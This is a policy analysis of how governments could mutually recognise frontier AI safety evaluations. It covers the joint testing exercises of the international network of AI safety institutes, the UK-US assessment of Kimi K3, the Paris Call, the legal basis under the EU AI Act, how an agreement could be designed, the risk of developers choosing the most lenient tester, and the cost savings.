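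UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* used two models as judges and had people check their decisions. The judges disagreed with the people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. If human graders passed an agent on 40 per cent of tasks, and a judge disagreed on 23 per cent, always by being too lenient, the judge's pass rate would be 63 per cent. A regulator that accepted foreign scores without knowing whether people or models had graded them could be badly misled.

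British, Australian and EU testers ran the cyber part on two open models. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task, and then changed one setting at a time. One model did worse as its answers became more random, while the other's results hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use produced almost no extra successes. The agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

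These exercises are good evidence that testers can find and fix their differences when they share code and transcripts, but weaker evidence that one institute could safely accept another's report without that work. The first exercise took about two months of weekly meetings to cover one model and three public tests. The American institute was not listed as a participant in the third.

### What the network agrees on

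UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points that members had agreed by February 2026. Testers should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the test settings to the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
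- describe each evaluation separately in their report;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- support their conclusions with uncertainty estimates and realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

All of this would help a regulator judge a foreign report, but none of it obliges anyone to accept one. Members also could not agree on five questions, which they left open. The two that bear directly on recognition are how flexible a standard report template should be and how much testers should share about methods that might help others reproduce a dangerous ability. The other three are whether tests need a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what to prioritise on a small budget, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

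In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and published its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests graded by software or another model. It recommends grading every model's answers the same way but allows the prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. To measure a model's full ability, testers should look for the prompts that suit it best and record every change.

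The guidance leaves out the evaluations that matter most for frontier safety: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice may need most of these. The network's common methods can therefore help other countries recognise some test data, but not the conclusions drawn from it.

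Members expect to work on agents next. The EU's AI Office, France, Canada and Singapore have also written papers on the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these papers, including a French one that advises testers with little money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the results could change a decision.

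### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came closest to a shared official conclusion about a model near the frontier. NIST published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. The two institutes reported one set of findings under both names. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. In 41 software attack tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models achieved it in 20 of those tasks on average.

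The institutes' quick evaluation included only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was much less certain than other models' scores because it was based on a single benchmark, while theirs drew on several.

Even with identical methods, two honest testers could have reached different conclusions. Suppose Kimi K3's true chance of completing the network attack was 10 per cent and two institutes each made ten attempts. Each would have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success at all. The chance that one would see a success and the other would not is:

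2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 45 per cent

One institute would then report that the model could complete the attack, and the other that it had not. By working together, the two institutes avoided a public disagreement caused by luck. An agreement between countries that test separately would need a rule for these cases, such as combining the attempts or counting any success as proof that the model can do the task.

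Britain and Canada also renewed a partnership in October under which they will explore coordinated evaluations and work on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Coordinating evaluations could mean dividing up the work, which would be a step towards relying on each other's results.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories commit to building a common framework, with common technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.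 The declaration gives the network a role in making results easier to compare.

The commitments on independent testing are looser. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already allows some outside tests could probably keep that promise without changing anything. No government promises to accept another government's evaluation results.

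Sources differ on who signed the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, but Stanciuc counts ten companies, while the Dutch list has nine and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference.

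The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

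That criticism is fair if the aim is to restrain developers. But the promise of a standard format is still useful to a government that wants its tests accepted abroad, because foreign regulators can't recognise reports they can't compare. Governments would have to negotiate the legal side of recognition separately.

### Whether EU law allows it

The EU matters most here because it sets the clearest duties on outside evaluation. Nothing in the AI Act prevents the AI Office from using a foreign institute's results as evidence. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the article does not require those experts to come from the EU. The Code of Practice's criteria for outside evaluators concern expertise and security, not nationality. A Korean developer could therefore ask a qualified Korean tester to evaluate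 its model and include the results in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office.

But the AI Office has no duty to accept the Korean tester's findings. It can ask for more information, run its own tests or reach a different conclusion. Article 39 provides for recognition of foreign testing bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some face-recognition products, and not general-purpose models.

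A binding agreement on frontier models would therefore need a new legal basis, and the member states would have to authorise the Commission to negotiate it. The AI Office could more quickly publish guidance on which foreign evaluations it will normally treat as good evidence. The guidance would not bind a court, but it would give developers enough confidence to plan their tests.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommended something similar for Britain and the EU. It listed mutual recognition of evaluation results as an area for collaboration and suggested starting with a memorandum of understanding, which is non-binding. When the paper was written in March 2025, the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. By July the Office was one of the three network members running the cyber tests on agents.

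### Drafting an agreement

The agreement should start with tests that already have common methods, such as automatically graded tests of general ability, and add cyber tests as their methods mature. It should let each government decide how much risk to accept. It also has to identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 came back in July with a new filter, so a regulator would have learned little about the version on sale from a test of its June safeguards.

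Testers need to agree on the number of attempts, the time or text allowed, the tools, the grading and how they report uncertainty. Before accepting each other's results, they could all run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare scores. If scores had to fall within two points of each other, the maths scores in the 2024 exercise would have failed at first and passed after the correction. The reading scores would have failed until the teams agreed on how much effort to put into the instructions.

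Assessing foreign testers can take years after a treaty is signed. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American regulators did not finish assessing the EU's 28 national inspectorates until July 2019. An AI agreement could accredit testers for one kind of risk at a time, so that an institute with good cybersecurity staff could have its cyber evaluations recognised before it hired biologists.

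Testers also have to be independent. Canada's government runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute and plans to buy a stake in Cohere. Even if the institute evaluates Cohere's models honestly, a foreign regulator could reasonably ask for a tester whose government has not invested in the company.

A regulator needs details of an evaluation to trust its result, but those details can help attackers, and they spoil the test if developers train their models on its questions. The Canadian institute's answer is selective disclosure, in which evaluators explain the purpose and method openly but hold back dangerous material. A recognition agreement could have three layers: a public summary, a confidential report for partner regulators, and test questions that never leave the institute that wrote them. Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators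 under a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

The harder problem is that some developers might stop giving Britain's AISI early access to their models if it had to pass every finding to the AI Office. AISI depends on developers to submit their models, while the AI Office can fine developers. Thurnherr and colleagues point to this difference and suggest that the institutions keep some sensitive work separate, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The agreement could require the developer's consent before sharing, and allow the AI Office to treat a refusal as a reason to run its own test.

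Recognition can lapse when one side changes its rules. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its recognition agreement with Switzerland during a wider political dispute. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the requirements for companies from outside the EU. AI rules and tests change much faster than those for medical devices. The network's testers acknowledged that the maths and reading tests they used in 2024 were probably too easy for leading models. Putting the methods in a technical annex would let testers revise them without renegotiating the agreement. Each result should also have an expiry date.

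A country that accepts foreign results should still be able to check some of them. Suppose a foreign institute passes 20 models and is wrong about two. If a partner country retested five at random and its tests were perfect, it would have a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one of the mistakes. It should therefore also choose some models because they look risky. Routine retests can happen after release to avoid delaying the developer, unless there is evidence of serious danger.

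Governments need to be able to stop relying on a testing institute without ending the whole agreement. They could suspend an institute for one kind of test, give it time to correct a mistake, and suspend it immediately if it invented results or lost a developer's model weights. The agreement should also settle whether a suspended institute's earlier results remain valid, since developers will already be selling models that depend on them.

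### Avoiding a search for the easiest approval

If countries recognise each other's evaluations, developers have a reason to choose the most lenient tester. Suppose three countries each test models, and their chances of missing a dangerous ability are 5, 10 and 30 per cent. If a model must pass all three tests and the testers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss the danger is 0.15 per cent. If passing any one test is enough, a careless developer will pick the weakest tester, and the chance rises to 30 per cent. Choosing the tester at random would cut it to 15 per cent.

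The 0.15 per cent figure is too optimistic, because testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. An agreement on common methods would make results comparable, but it would also make a second test less useful as a check. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that Britain and the EU sometimes interpret the same results separately when a method is uncertain. An agreement could also let each institute add a few private tests.

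*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to put pressure on lenient governments. Countries would set up an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking whether each government applied the standards to developers on its territory.

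Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. Trager and colleagues' plan, which does not cover military AI, draws on the international bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

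Aviation already has a national version of this, in which the FAA rates foreign aviation regulators instead of individual airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Because the restriction applied to every Mexican airline, they all had a strong reason to press their government to improve its oversight.

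The plan has clear advantages for middle powers. A country with no frontier developer could still help to write the standards, and the international organisation wouldn't need to see the secrets of every model. A government that approved every model regardless of safety would lose certification, and its developers would lose their markets, so governments would no longer gain by using weak tests to attract companies.

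The bans would be hard to enforce, though. Almost any product might soon be made partly with AI, and a customs officer can't tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country. The bans would also have little effect if the United States and China stayed outside, because other countries depend on them for chips and models. Neither signed the much milder Paris Call. A smaller group of middle powers could still use the central idea by checking each other's regulators before accepting their results.

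### What recognition would save

Suppose three jurisdictions each require an outside test before release, each test takes 30 days, and the developer waits for the last approval before releasing the model anywhere. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that each test of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP costs about 410,000 euros. The two imaginary developers in the earlier example lost 82,000 euros and 8.2 million euros in earnings for each day of delay.

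| Arrangement | Test fees | Wait | Total cost, small developer | Total cost, large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, one after another | €1.23 million | 90 days | €8.61 million | €739 million |
| Three tests at the same time | €1.23 million | 30 days | €3.69 million | €247 million |
| One test, then three simultaneous 10-day reviews of the data | €0.41 million | 40 days | €3.69 million | €328 million |
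| One test, with its conclusions accepted everywhere | €0.41 million | 30 days | €2.87 million | €246 million |

Full acceptance of one test saves 820,000 euros in fees and 60 days compared with three tests in a row. Those days are worth 4.92 million euros to the small developer, six times the fees, and 492 million euros to the large developer, 600 times the fees.

Most of this saving doesn't require recognition, because the developer would save the same 60 days if the three governments tested at the same time. Recognition would then add only the 820,000 euros, about 0.4 per cent of the small developer's annual revenue of 200 million euros. Accepting data but reviewing it afterwards could cost a large developer more than three simultaneous tests, because a ten-day delay would cost it far more than the fees. Regulators who accept only data should therefore review it as it comes in.

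The table leaves out some drawbacks of simultaneous testing. A small developer might not have enough staff to help three teams at once, and good testers are scarce. Recognition would free two of the three teams to work on another model, which may matter more for safety than the fees do.

The saving would be smaller if the developer released the model in each market as soon as it passed there. If the markets were equally large, recognition would then save the equivalent of 30 days of worldwide earnings instead of 60, which is still worth 2.46 million euros to the small developer. Longer evaluations would increase the saving. The Future Society assumed that an evaluation at this size would last three months. Three 90-day tests in a row would take 270 days, and recognition would save 180 of them.

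Recognition would save the small developer nothing for now, because the EU is the only market in the earlier worked example that requires it to have an outside evaluation. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are still drafting their laws, so their legislators could include a provision accepting qualified foreign test data before any developer has to repeat a test. That would be easier than persuading four regulators to give up tests they had already set up.
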